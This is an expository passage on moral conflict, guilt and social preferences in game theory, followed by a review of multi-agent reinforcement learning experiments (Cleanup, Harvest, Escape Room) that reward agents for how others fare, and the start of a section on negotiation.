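Bernard Williams argued for the second premise in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). A person with two conflicting beliefs gives up the one that looks false and has no reason to regret losing it, whereas a person with two conflicting desires may act on one and still want the other. Williams thought that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire. Agamemnon must either sacrifice his daughter or abandon his expedition, and even if he chooses correctly, he was not mistaken in thinking he had the other duty, and he still feels it as regret.

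In *Moral Luck* (1976), Williams described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. A bystander may be very sorry about the death, but the driver wants to do something to make up for it, and people would think less of him if he did not. Williams called this "agent-regret". It differs from regret over a missed payoff, which is zero for a player who made the best available choice.

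The philosopher R. M. Hare thought such feelings were a by-product of good training. People learn to feel bad about breaking promises, and they still feel bad on the rare occasions when breaking one is right. He may be correct, but this only shows that "reasons" is the wrong word in the second premise, because a habit that makes people apologise changes their later conduct just as a reason would.

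Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, arrived at a related criticism from economics by separating sympathy from commitment. If news of other people's torture makes you feel ill, your concern is sympathy. If it leaves your own welfare untouched but you think torture wrong and will act to stop it, your concern is commitment. Helping out of sympathy makes the helper better off, so Sen called it egoistic in an important sense. Commitment can make a person choose something that they expect to be worse for them than an available alternative. (Game theorists also use "commitment" for binding oneself to a strategy, which is unrelated.)

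In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second boy asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have picked. This is a good reply if the first boy would have picked the small apple out of sympathy. His anger makes more sense if he would have picked it out of politeness, a rule he expected both of them to follow.

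The distinction between sympathy and commitment isn't always so clear. Peacock, who examined how Sen and his interpreters use "sympathy", concludes that altruism can belong with either, depending on the definition. The altruism weight w is ambiguous in the same way. A Row with w = 0.8 always cooperates in the 5-3-1-0 game, perhaps because Column's gains please it or because it thinks it has a duty to count them.

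Sen doubted that one ordering could describe what a person chooses, what is good for them and what they think is right. He proposed using "rankings of preference rankings", as quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012). He had already applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974), using three ways a player might rank the outcomes.

| Row's ranking | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Equilibria if both players have it |
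|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Assurance | Cooperate | Defect | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Other-regarding | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

A moral judgement might rank other-regarding preferences first, assurance preferences second and self-interested preferences last. Sen pointed out that two self-interested players would do better by their own standard if both acted as though they had other-regarding preferences, since each would get 3 points instead of 1. Acting on assurance preferences would also work if each player was confident that the other would cooperate.

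This still doesn't tell Row what to do. Suppose Row has the self-interested ranking, judges the other-regarding one morally better, and expects Column to cooperate. Row must now decide how much that moral judgement should count against 2 extra points. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments*, Sen raised this difficulty about John Harsanyi's earlier proposal, which gives each person an ethical and a subjective ordering but no basis for choosing when the two disagree. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) later formalised part of Sen's criticism and explored alternatives to the usual axiom of revealed preference, which assumes that people consistently maximise one utility function.

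In her 2001 comment on Sen, *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"*, Elizabeth Anderson argues that it can be rational to act against one's own preferences because committed people ask a different question. A prisoner who thinks as a separate individual asks "What should I do?" and confesses, while one who thinks of the two prisoners as a group asks "What should we do?", to which the sensible answer is that both stay silent. On Anderson's account, people have to settle who they are before they can settle which principle of choice is rational. Colman similarly suggests that players in coordination games reason as "we". A prisoner who identifies with the group and also wants to go home has an answer to each question, but it is hard to see how the prisoner could use either one to decide which to ask.

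Hausman's reply to both Sen and Anderson is that a preference is a total evaluation, which already includes sympathy, duty and group loyalty, so nobody can act on a commitment against their preferences. He can accept the second premise and deny that it is an objection, because the total does not have to show what went into it.

If we accept this reply, preference no longer measures welfare, since people may prefer what is worse for them. The total also predicts less than the reasons would. Suppose two Rows have the same payoff matrix in the first game and both behave as if w = 0.8, one out of affection for Column and the other because of a promise. If Column then insults them both, the affectionate Row's weight may well fall below 2/3 in the next game, while the other Row's promise still stands.

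### Guilt as a price

Guilt terms seem to be the best answer to the third premise, because they put the aftermath of a choice inside the utility function, and they do predict behaviour. Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, treat guilt as negative utility and virtue as positive utility, and ask how a society would use the two to maximise welfare, given that instilling them takes resources. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, apply a similar model to law. The prospect of guilt and shame can deter people from breaking rules, which saves the state some enforcement spending, but these emotions also do real social harm.

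Elster (1998), in *Emotions and Economic Theory*, asked how emotion and self-interest combine when they favour different actions, and rejected the idea that guilt is simply a cost. He imagined someone who wants to steal a library book and can buy a pill that removes guilt. If guilt were only a cost, this person would buy the pill if it was cheap enough and steal the book. Elster thought that anyone whom guilt could deter from stealing would feel too guilty to buy the pill, because taking it in order to steal is as bad as stealing.

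In the 5-3-1-0 game, suppose Row has guilt sensitivity θ = 1 and Column cooperates, fully expecting Row to do the same. Row gets 3 from cooperating and only 2 from exploiting Column, so it cooperates. With a pill that removes guilt and costs 1 point, exploiting Column is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The formula predicts that Row will buy the pill at any price below 2 points, whereas Elster's argument predicts that Row will refuse it even if it is free.

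The pill also helps distinguish sympathy from commitment. Someone who helps only out of sympathy, because another's suffering distresses them, could take a pill for the distress instead, but a pill would not address a committed person's objection to the act itself.

Elster's case is a thought experiment, but some real behaviour closely resembles taking the pill. People cross the road to avoid a charity collector, and some players in the dictator role pay to avoid a game in which they would have shared. Noor and Ren's (2022) model in *Temptation and Guilt* can explain this behaviour without assuming that people find it morally acceptable. Each person has a normative ranking u and a temptation ranking v, and chooses the option with the highest u + v.

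Suppose a woman assigns u = 3 and v = 0 to donating, and u = 0 and v = 5 to keeping her money. If she meets the collector, she will keep the money, because u + v is 5 for keeping and 3 for donating. In Noor and Ren's formula, the normative value of a situation is the u of what she will choose there, minus the effort of resisting temptation. This value is 0 whether or not she crosses the road to avoid the collector, so her moral ranking gives her no reason to cross. She crosses because keeping the money without guilt is more tempting than keeping it with guilt. Noor and Ren argue that we should expect her to feel guilty about crossing, too.

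A defender of the cost model could add another guilt term for avoiding guilt, but avoiding that guilt would then need its own term, and so on. Noor and Ren accept this regress and handle it by assuming that temptation weakens with distance in time, so choices made far enough ahead reveal the moral ranking. In their example, a workaholic turns off her phone's notifications for the evening so that she can work without guilt, but makes future plans with friends and family that will force her to stop. At the earliest stage of their model, each plan has a single utility, but it is calculated from two rankings that disagree, so Noor and Ren concede a good deal to Elster.

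The choice of model can reverse the practical advice. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues found that people used a "do not disturb" option to avoid fundraisers at their door, and concluded that the visits made donors worse off. Noor and Ren suggest that the visits might instead help people behave as they think they should, but do not try to establish which explanation is true.

*Moral Masochism*, by Inbar, Pizarro and colleagues, reports experimental evidence that guilt affects later conduct. Participants who wrote about a past event that had made them feel guilty gave themselves stronger electric shocks than those who wrote about feeling sad or about something neutral, and the stronger the shocks, the more their guilt eased. In keeping with the cost model, this can be described as accepting pain in exchange for relief, though it's doubtful that they would have seen a painless pill as an acceptable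 substitute. The experiment supports the third premise for guilt in general, but it was not designed to show whether people also feel guilty after choosing rightly, the case Williams had in mind.

### Putting amends into the outcome

A modeller can also answer the third premise by describing outcomes in more detail, which utility theory allows. For example, the modeller can extend "Row defects and Column cooperates" to "Row defects, Column cooperates, and Row then repays 2 points", and let Row rank these longer outcomes.

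A fixed altruism weight w cannot explain both the exploitation and such a repayment. Row exploits a cooperator only if w is below 2/3. Row hands over a point afterwards only if w is above 1, because Row loses 1 and values Column's gain at w.

A utility function with a guilt term can lead an agent to exploit its partner and then compensate it. Suppose the guilt weight θ is 1.5 and Column has cooperated. Row believes that Column saw a 0.4 chance of Row cooperating, and so expected 1.2 points. If Row exploits Column, Row gets 5 points minus 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 for guilt, which leaves 3.2, more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. If Row can then transfer points, it gives Column the 1.2 that Column expected, which removes the guilt and leaves Row with 5 − 1.2 = 3.8.

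But the chance to repay can also make a guilty player behave worse. Suppose Column thought Row had a 0.5 chance of cooperating, and so expected 1.5 points. Row's guilt from exploiting Column would be 2.25, which outweighs the 2 points gained, so Row cooperates. If Row knows that it can repay later, and Column does not foresee this, Row does better by defecting and handing over 1.5. Row ends up with 3.5 and Column with 1.5, whereas both would have had 3 if Row had cooperated. The formula therefore lets Row use amends to make defecting worthwhile. Williams's driver, by contrast, pays compensation because he killed a child, and would not think that the payment made the killing acceptable.

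A modeller who uses longer descriptions of outcomes also concedes much of the second premise, because they have to know Row's rejected reason to decide which amends to list and how Row ranks them. If modellers may add any detail they like, no behaviour can contradict the theory, which is also a problem for language-based preferences.

The force of the fourth premise depends on what the model is for. Predicting one round between strangers may require only the ranking, and Kaplow and Shavell's planner may need to know only how strongly guilt deters. Someone who will deal with the same agent again has more reason to ask what it does after letting a partner down.

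### Small improvements

Theorists can also drop the first premise and let an agent leave some pairs of options unranked. Robert Aumann worked out a utility theory without completeness in 1962. In such a theory, an agent may prefer neither A nor B without being indifferent between them.

Philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang, test whether someone is indifferent between two options by slightly improving one of them. Suppose someone has no preference between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and the law firm then adds $100 to its salary. If the two careers were exactly equal before, law must now be better, so a person who still has no preference was not indifferent.

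The person might instead be uncertain which career is better for them, and $100 may be too little to settle the doubt. The test alone can't rule this out, although more information should eventually help someone who is uncertain and may not help someone whose reasons conflict.

A larger limitation is that the test detects only conflicts that the agent has not settled. Agamemnon may rank his options so firmly that no small improvement to the rejected one would change his choice, and still feel bound by the duty he rejected. A model of his situation has to represent each consideration separately, even after it has ranked the options.

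Games with vector payoffs keep a player's concerns separate by giving each outcome a list of numbers, one for each thing the player cares about. A player definitely prefers one outcome to another if it is better on some items and worse on none. Lloyd Shapley studied the equilibria of such games in the 1950s. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, researchers also train agents on several rewards at once. Many of these systems then add the rewards together with fixed weights, so the agent is again trained on a single number. Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that designers should often keep the rewards separate.

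### Loyalty against gain in the 5-3-1-0 game

Suppose Row cares about gain, measured by its own points, and about loyalty, measured by Column's points. Whatever Column does, Row gets more points for itself by defecting and more for Column by cooperating. If Row cannot rank loyalty against gain, it has no preferred move, and the same is true of Column if it has the same concerns. An equilibrium is now a pair of moves where neither player would prefer to switch. All four combinations meet this definition, so the model doesn't rule out any of them.

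Most agents could probably say a little more than this. Row might be sure that a point for Column is worth between a tenth and half of a point for itself, but be unable to narrow the range further. It then prefers a move only if that move is better at every weight in the range. The thresholds are still 2/3 against a cooperator and 1/4 against a defector.

| Both players' range for w | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Equilibria |
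|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.45 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates and the other defects |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Defect | No preference | All except mutual cooperation |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | No preference | Cooperate | All except mutual defection |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | No preference | No preference | All four |

Sophie Bade proved in 2005 that the equilibria of games with incomplete preferences are those that would arise if each player completed its ranking in some way. With weights ranging from 0.1 to 0.8, both players might act on 0.8 and cooperate, both might act on 0.1 and defect, or they might act on different weights.

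An analyst who replaced that range with its midpoint, 0.45, would call the game Chicken and rule out mutual cooperation and mutual defection, although these players could reach either. Estimating w from behaviour has a similar problem. If Row exploits a cooperator once and cooperates with one the next time, the analyst may conclude that Row's w is about 2/3 and that Row makes mistakes.

The small-improvement test can separate these explanations. If w is exactly 2/3, both replies to a cooperator are worth 5 and Row is indifferent. If Row's payoff from mutual cooperation then rises from 3 to 3.1, cooperating is worth 5.1 to the indifferent Row, which should now always cooperate. For the torn Row, cooperating is then worth 3.4 at the lowest weight and 5.5 at the highest, while defecting is worth 5 at both, so it still has no preference. The width of the conflict can be measured by how many extra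 points it would take for every weight to favour the same move. Relative to the original payoffs, that is more than 1.7 for cooperating or more than 0.4 for defecting.

An agent with gaps in its ranking can make a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Suppose Row holds an outcome that pays it 3.1 and Column 3. Row might swap this for the outcome that pays 5 and 0, because it prefers neither to the other, and then swap that for the outcome that pays 3 and 3 for the same reason. Row has lost a tenth of a point and Column has gained nothing. Row can avoid this by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. It then has to remember what it gave up, and two Rows with the same preferences may respond differently to the same offer if they have given up different options.

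### Ambivalence in an artificial agent

Researchers could look for this kind of memory in a software agent without deciding whether the agent feels anything. In functional terms, an agent is ambivalent if a consideration that was outweighed in one choice still affects its later choices in a way that the later payoffs do not explain. Failing the small-improvement test would be further evidence of an unsettled conflict, though an agent that had settled its conflict would pass.

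A very simple program could meet this definition. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 0.5 on its partner's points in the 5-3-1-0 game, and raises the weight to 0.8 for one round after exploiting a cooperator. Against a partner who always cooperates, it alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. It averages 4 points a round and its partner averages 1.5. An agent that chose each move by tossing a coin would average the same in the long run. The two agents differ in the order of their moves, since the first always cooperates after exploiting its partner and the second does so half the time.

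An experimenter would have to exclude more ordinary explanations for generosity after defecting. The agent may want to regain its partner's goodwill, so the later choice should be anonymous and final. It may also dislike being ahead. With α = β = 0.6, an inequity-averse Row that defects out of fear and then finds that Column cooperated would hand over 2.5 points to make the scores equal. It would do the same if a die roll had given it the lead. An agent that makes amends only for a lead it gained by its own move is closer to Williams's driver.

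An apology from a language model is weak evidence, because models learn from text that contains many apologies and may apologise without changing their later behaviour. Inconsistent choices are not much better evidence, because developers usually have models pick their words partly at random. A noisy agent with a weight near 2/3 should cooperate somewhat more often when the payoff for cooperating rises by 0.1, but detecting the change might take hundreds of trials.

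The program that raises its weight after exploiting a partner still maximises a single number in each round, so an agent can be ambivalent in this functional sense and still have a utility function. A single function over whole histories of play could also produce the same moves. But no fixed function of the current round's points could, because the program alternates between two strict preferences even though it faces the same points every round.

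## Reinforcement learning agents rewarded for how others fare

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the sum of its rewards, usually giving later ones slightly less weight. Designers can add a term to the reward, which is called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues identified a class of shaping terms that leave the best policy unchanged. Terms that represent social preferences fall outside this class because they are meant to change which policy is best.

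Learning is harder when several agents train together. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that each improvement in one agent's policy changes the environment for all the others. The learners may therefore never find a good equilibrium even if the game has one. A group can also do badly because the game has no good equilibrium. Concern for others can help with either problem, but an amount small enough to only help learners find a good equilibrium may be useless when none exists.

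### Apples, a river and a beam

In a sequential social dilemma, which Joel Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2017, an agent cooperates or defects through a policy it follows over many steps, rather than with a single move as in a matrix game. To check that an environment is such a dilemma, researchers can make some agents follow a cooperative policy and others a selfish one, and record the average payoff to each kind. These averages replace the matrix game's payoffs T, R, P and S. Every agent must earn more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection or from being exploited, and must have a reason to defect, whether greed, fear or both. Chicken and the Stag Hunt can therefore qualify as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

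One widely used example is Cleanup. In the version McKee and colleagues describe, five agents move around a 25-by-18 grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only the 15-by-15 window around it. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it picks. Apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier and stop growing above a certain level of pollution. An agent can clean a little of the river at a time, but it has to leave the orchard to do so and earns nothing for it. Each agent would do best to pick apples while the others clean. Agents can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the shooter.

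In Harvest, apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so an agent that picks the last apple in a patch gains 1 point and destroys the patch for everyone.

Selfish agents do badly in Cleanup. The ones McKee and colleagues trained started with negative scores because untrained agents fire the beam often. They soon learned to stop firing, but they did not learn to keep the river clean, and they ended with a group total of about −10 points per episode.

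### Sums, gaps and angles

Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer (2018) trained agents on a weighted sum of their own and others' rewards, the linear altruism described earlier. For two agents, the sum is (1 − α) · r_own + α · r_other. According to Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that such rewards make learners more likely to converge to the good equilibrium in Stag Hunts.

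The Stag Hunt used earlier shows why. A weight of w on the partner's payoff lowers the cut-off for hunting stag from a 1/3 chance that the partner does so to (1 − 2w)/(3 + 3w), or about 0.13 at w = 1/4. Suppose two untrained agents each hunt stag a fifth of the time. That is below the cut-off for selfish agents, so they learn to hunt hares, but above it for agents with w = 1/4, who learn to hunt stag. Both equilibria exist at any weight up to 1/2, so this amount of altruism changes only which one the agents learn.

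In the 5-3-1-0 game, a weight below the threshold of 1/4 does not help, because a more successful learner just defects sooner.

Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) adapted Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion to games that last many steps. Comparing rewards step by step would make no sense in such games, because an agent that picks an apple now would count as richer than one that picked an apple a moment ago. They therefore compared smoothed rewards, in which past rewards fade gradually:

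e_i(t) = γλ · e_i(t − 1) + r_i(t)

U_i(t) = r_i(t) − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

Here γ is the discount factor, λ sets how fast past rewards fade, N is the number of agents, and the sums run over all the other agents. As before, α weights the penalty for being behind and β the penalty for being ahead. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) summarises the results: dislike of being ahead sustained cleaning in Cleanup, and dislike of being behind sustained punishment in Harvest.

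Smoothing increases the effect of β, because a single apple counts as a lead for many steps. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, an apple picked while nobody else is eating brings penalties totaling about 8.5β. If β is above about 0.12, the agent gets more reward by leaving the apple on the tree. Mohamed and colleagues saw this in Cleanup, where the inequity-averse agents they trained with a strong penalty for being ahead stopped eating.

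McKee and colleagues calculated their penalty, described earlier, from an angle θ, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. The agent maximises

U = r_own − k · |θ_target − θ|

where k sets the strength of the preference. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° aims at equality, and 90° aims to leave everything to others. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time for each episode. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. The table gives the average group reward at the end of training.

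| Population | Average target | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical targets | 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Identical targets | 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Identical targets | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied targets | 15° | 553 | 0 |
| Varied targets | 30° | 659 | 2 |
| Varied targets | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Varied targets | 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Varied targets | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The 45° agents probably failed in Cleanup because the angle depends only on the ratio of others' reward to an agent's own. Five agents with one apple each meet the target as well as five agents with 400 each, so the preference gives them no reason to clean the river.

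The best result in Cleanup came from a varied population, and McKee and colleagues argue that diversity helps agents learn more general policies. The group totals are weak evidence for this. No population had identical targets of 75°, so the high score may be due to the angle rather than the variety. The two kinds of population can be compared directly only at 45°. Both earned almost nothing there in Cleanup, and the difference of 98 between them in Harvest is less than half the standard deviation among the varied populations. A clearer finding is that identical altruists earned a lot as a group, but most of the reward went to a few agents.

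### Learning how much to share

In all these methods, an experimenter chooses how much each agent's reward depends on how others fare. *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022) lets agents adjust this themselves to try to lower the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. In the prison story, both prisoners confess at the only equilibrium and serve 10 years between them, while the lowest possible total is 4 years, so the price of anarchy is 2.5.

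Each agent divides responsibility for its own loss among the group. If an agent keeps 90 per cent of its loss, takes on 30 per cent of a second agent's and 50 per cent of a third's, it tries to minimise

0.9 · f1 + 0.3 · f2 + 0.5 · f3

where f1, f2 and f3 are the original losses. Each agent's shares of its own loss add up to 1, so the group's total loss stays the same. The shares cannot be negative, which rules out spite.

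If each prisoner passes a fraction a of its own loss to the other, w is a/(1 − a), so they play a Stag Hunt when a is between 0.2 and 0.5. Both confessing is still an equilibrium in that range, so the price of anarchy stays at 2.5, although the prisoners may learn to cooperate. Above a = 0.5, the price of anarchy drops to 1.

The price of anarchy is usually impractical to calculate exactly, so Gemp and colleagues derived an upper bound that agents can estimate as they learn. Agents start out selfish and receive a small penalty for becoming less so. In the reinforcement learning version, an agent makes a small random change to its shares and keeps it for a number of training steps. If its loss rises, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Gemp and colleagues report better results for individuals and groups in several dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma and a traffic network where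 adding a road can slow everyone down. The method doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome, because the bound covers only strategies near the agents' current ones.

### Why not train on the total?

A designer who can set every agent's reward could reward them all for the group's total instead of giving them social preferences. With enough training, this might seem guaranteed to maximize that total.

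A shared reward makes it hard for an agent to tell what it did right. If one agent picks apples while another wanders about, both get the same reward. Du and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

Wei and colleagues' experiments show how much difference it can make. They trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Their own agents maximised

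U = (s · R_own^ρ + (1 − s) · R_other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, and s is the weight on its own. When ρ = 1, this is the usual weighted sum. Lower values penalise inequality. They used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these settings, an agent values 100 points for each of them at 100, but nothing for itself and 200 for its partner at only 34. On a plain weighted sum, the second outcome would be worth 140, and the agent would prefer to do all the cleaning.

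| Trained on | Runs where both cleaned | Runs where one cleaned | Group reward per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 120 |
| Group average | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 180 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 140 |
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 310 |

The selfish pairs behaved as players do in Chicken, with one agent cleaning and the other benefiting from its work. Agents trained on the group average did the same, although both would have received a higher reward with the policies of the combined agents. Their preferences therefore cannot explain the shortfall. Learning either stopped too early or settled on an inferior equilibrium, as perfect altruists do when both choose B in the matching game. The fairness term seems to have helped by making one-sided cleaning unattractive.

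The evidence is limited to groups of two agents, and Wei and colleagues searched for good values of s and ρ before the comparison. In the easier version, both agents cleaned in only 6 of 10 runs. In Harvest, the combined agents earned 720, compared with 580 for agents trained on the group average, but each method had only one training run.

A second reply to the objection is that often no single designer controls all the agents. A company can choose the objective of its own delivery robots but not of a competitor's. In some games, controlling one agent is enough to get both to cooperate. If one hunter in the Stag Hunt has w above 1/2, it always hunts stag, and a selfish partner that learns this does best to join it, so both get 5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, a selfish partner would keep defecting and take all the gains.

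This reply is a better justification for social preferences than for most of the experiments. The experimenters usually gave every agent the same kind of preference, tuned the weights for the whole group, and let the agents see one another's rewards. Agents with different owners are also likely to differ in what they can do and earn. Two papers from 2026 try to address unequal agents and hidden rewards.

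### Agents of unequal power

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) starts from a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Column has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever the players choose. The table shows each player's years in prison, with Row's first.

| | Column refuses | Column confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Row refuses | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| Row confesses | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

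Inequity aversion makes Column more likely to confess. Whatever Row does, confessing saves Column 1 year and narrows the gap between their sentences by 3 years, so Column's gain from confessing rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. Row, who always has the shorter sentence, refuses to confess if β is above 1/3. Row then cooperates and Column exploits it, because Column treats the effect of an old conviction as unfairness by Row.

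Demir and colleagues propose comparing how well each agent does relative to its own range:

ê_i = (e_i − e_i,min) / (e_i,max − e_i,min)

where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest smoothed rewards the agent has had so far. In the example, both prisoners then score 0.67 if both refuse, and there is no gap to close. If only one confesses, it scores 1 and the other 0. With β of at least 1 on this scale, mutual refusal becomes an equilibrium, though mutual confession is still one too.

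Agents with more influence on the environment also have their social term multiplied by a larger factor. Agents compare themselves with others using local information. When two agents can see each other, they exchange their latest figures, including any they have received about agents out of view.

They tested the three changes together in two games, Harvest and Coins. In Coins, an agent that picks up a coin of the other agent's colour gains 1 point, and the other agent loses 2. In one version of Harvest, five agents got 1.5 points per apple and five got 0.5. They trained each method ten times.

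Ordinary inequity aversion did badly in Harvest. With α set to 3, if all ten agents picked apples at the same rate, each low-reward agent's penalty for being behind would be about 30 times what it earned from apples. In training, the low-reward agents stopped moving and the others took the apples. Since eating more would have reduced the penalty, stopping looks like a failure of learning rather than a best reply.

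Agents with a 45° target failed in another way. High-reward and low-reward agents fired equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game after being hit. Demir and colleagues conclude that low-reward agents were targeting high-reward agents to narrow the gap in rewards. The revised methods removed this difference and raised returns. In Coins, they also led agents to collect mostly coins of their own colour, and did so faster than the original methods.

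The experiments don't show which of the three changes mattered most, and Demir and colleagues set the influence factors by hand. Judging agents by their own range also assumes that an agent's advantage is unfair only if the agent does unusually well by its own standards. An agent that has always done badly has a low maximum, so it can score highly while earning little. This may be reasonable when the disadvantage comes from a previous conviction, but many people would not accept it when the advantage comes from inherited wealth.

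### When rewards are private

Demir and colleagues' agents still have to report their rewards honestly to one another. Mohamed and colleagues drop this requirement. During training, each agent sees what the others observe and do, but not their rewards. It learns to predict its own reward from its own experience, then uses what it has learned to estimate the others' rewards. For example, an agent that has earned a point for eating an apple will estimate that another agent also earns a point for eating one.

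The estimates can be used in learning in two ways. One method uses them to compute a social preference term, which it adds to the agent's reward. The other leaves the reward unchanged and uses the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action. This second method doesn't maximise any fixed utility function, so it is unclear whether it changes the equilibria.

The simplest test, Escape Room, separates the problem of incentives from that of learning. Three of five agents must pull a lever at the same time, losing 1 point each, so that the other two can leave through a door and get 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Selfish agents never learned to pull. Suppose an agent also values the other four's average reward, with weight α. If two others are pulling, joining them loses the agent 1 point and raises that average by 5, so pulling is worthwhile when α is above 0.2. If nobody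 else pulls, the agent only loses a point by pulling, so "nobody pulls" remains an equilibrium alongside the good one that altruism creates.

Benevolent agents that saw the true rewards found the good equilibrium and reached 17. Agents that added estimated rewards to their own stayed at 0 because no agent ever got through the door, so they never learned that doing so was worth 10 points. Mohamed and colleagues then got learning started by adding a look-ahead, which estimates what another agent is likely to earn from its current position. The method that changes reinforcement instead of reward averaged 15.7 without the look-ahead.

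The table shows group totals and the poorest agent's reward in Cleanup (five agents) and Harvest (seven agents), averaged over eight training runs that were not used for tuning. "Benevolent" agents value the others' average reward.

| Agents | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: poorest | Harvest: total | Harvest: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
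| Benevolent, estimates guide reinforcement | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, true rewards | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates and look-ahead | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

Agents can evidently learn to cooperate without seeing each other's rewards. The table also shows that the total is a poor measure of success, because it doesn't reflect how evenly the agents share apples and work. In Cleanup, benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most apples, but the two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, and the poorest got no apples. Inequity-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead produced 12 per cent fewer apples but shared the apples and the work much more evenly. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended up firing at one another.

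In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents achieved a higher total with estimates than with true rewards, but only the version with estimates had the look-ahead. The look-ahead takes into account that an agent that has just cleaned the river has few apples but that more will soon grow for it. Without the look-ahead, the total with estimates was about half as large and lower than the total with true rewards, so the results do not show that estimates are better.

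As another baseline in Harvest, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents whose own reward was rescaled, with no information about others. These agents reached a total of 302, and the poorest of them got 31, more than under any social preference. Some of the improvement over selfish agents may therefore come from changing the size of the reward signal, which affects how well an agent learns, rather than from concern for others.

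The look-ahead also failed when agents could see only part of the map. In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents that used it earned nothing, although their reward estimates remained accurate. Adding it to agents with true rewards reduced their total from 573 to 0. The look-ahead required estimating another agent's prospects from an unfamiliar part of the map, and the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Benevolent agents that used estimates to guide reinforcement still produced about 1,280 apples.

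In Escape Room, the same agents took the penalty for pulling the lever in every episode. To share the penalty more evenly, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent keep a record of everyone's estimated rewards over past episodes and give less weight to its own gains when it was ahead. In one set of runs with five agents, the poorest agent's average reward rose from −1 to 1.3, but the group's total fell from 17 to about 13. All the agents now pulled the lever sometimes, but they did not coordinate. If each of five agents pulls with probability 0.35, exactly three pull only 18 per cent of the time. Giving the agents a shared record of true rewards hardly helped, because they still had no way to agree on whose turn it was to pull.

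An agent that estimates others' rewards from its own may also be wrong about what they value. In one test, two of the five Cleanup agents got 2 points per apple instead of 1. Agents that estimated others' rewards still shared more evenly than agents that saw the true rewards. But even the agents that saw the true rewards did not take the difference into account when dividing the apples, so the test could not show whether ignorance of others' values does harm.

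The method is also less private than it sounds. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have no reason to tell each other their objectives. To train with this method, the manufacturers would have to share everything their cars observe and do, which they might be even less willing to do.

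## Negotiating agents that count the counterpart's gains and losses

An agent in Cleanup or Harvest can help or harm the others without their consent, but a negotiated deal requires both sides to agree. If the talks fail, each side receives a fallback payoff called its disagreement point. Concern for the other side therefore affects what an agent will accept as well as what it asks for, and an agent that cares too much may accept a deal that gives it almost nothing.

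### An illustration: dividing 100 units

Suppose two agents have 100 units to divide, and each gets 20 if they fail to agree. An agent that puts a weight w on the other's payoff values failure at 20 + 20w. A deal that gives it x units is worth x + w(100 − x), so for w below 1 it accepts when

x ≥ (20 + 20w − 100w) / (1 − w)

A selfish agent accepts anything from 20 up. The minimum rises to 40 at w = −0.5 and to 50 at w = −1, so two agents at −1 can agree only on an equal split. Two agents below −1 cannot agree on anything. But an agent at −1 gets between 50 and 80 from any deal with a selfish counterpart, while a selfish agent might get as little as 20. This is one reason an agent might become spiteful.

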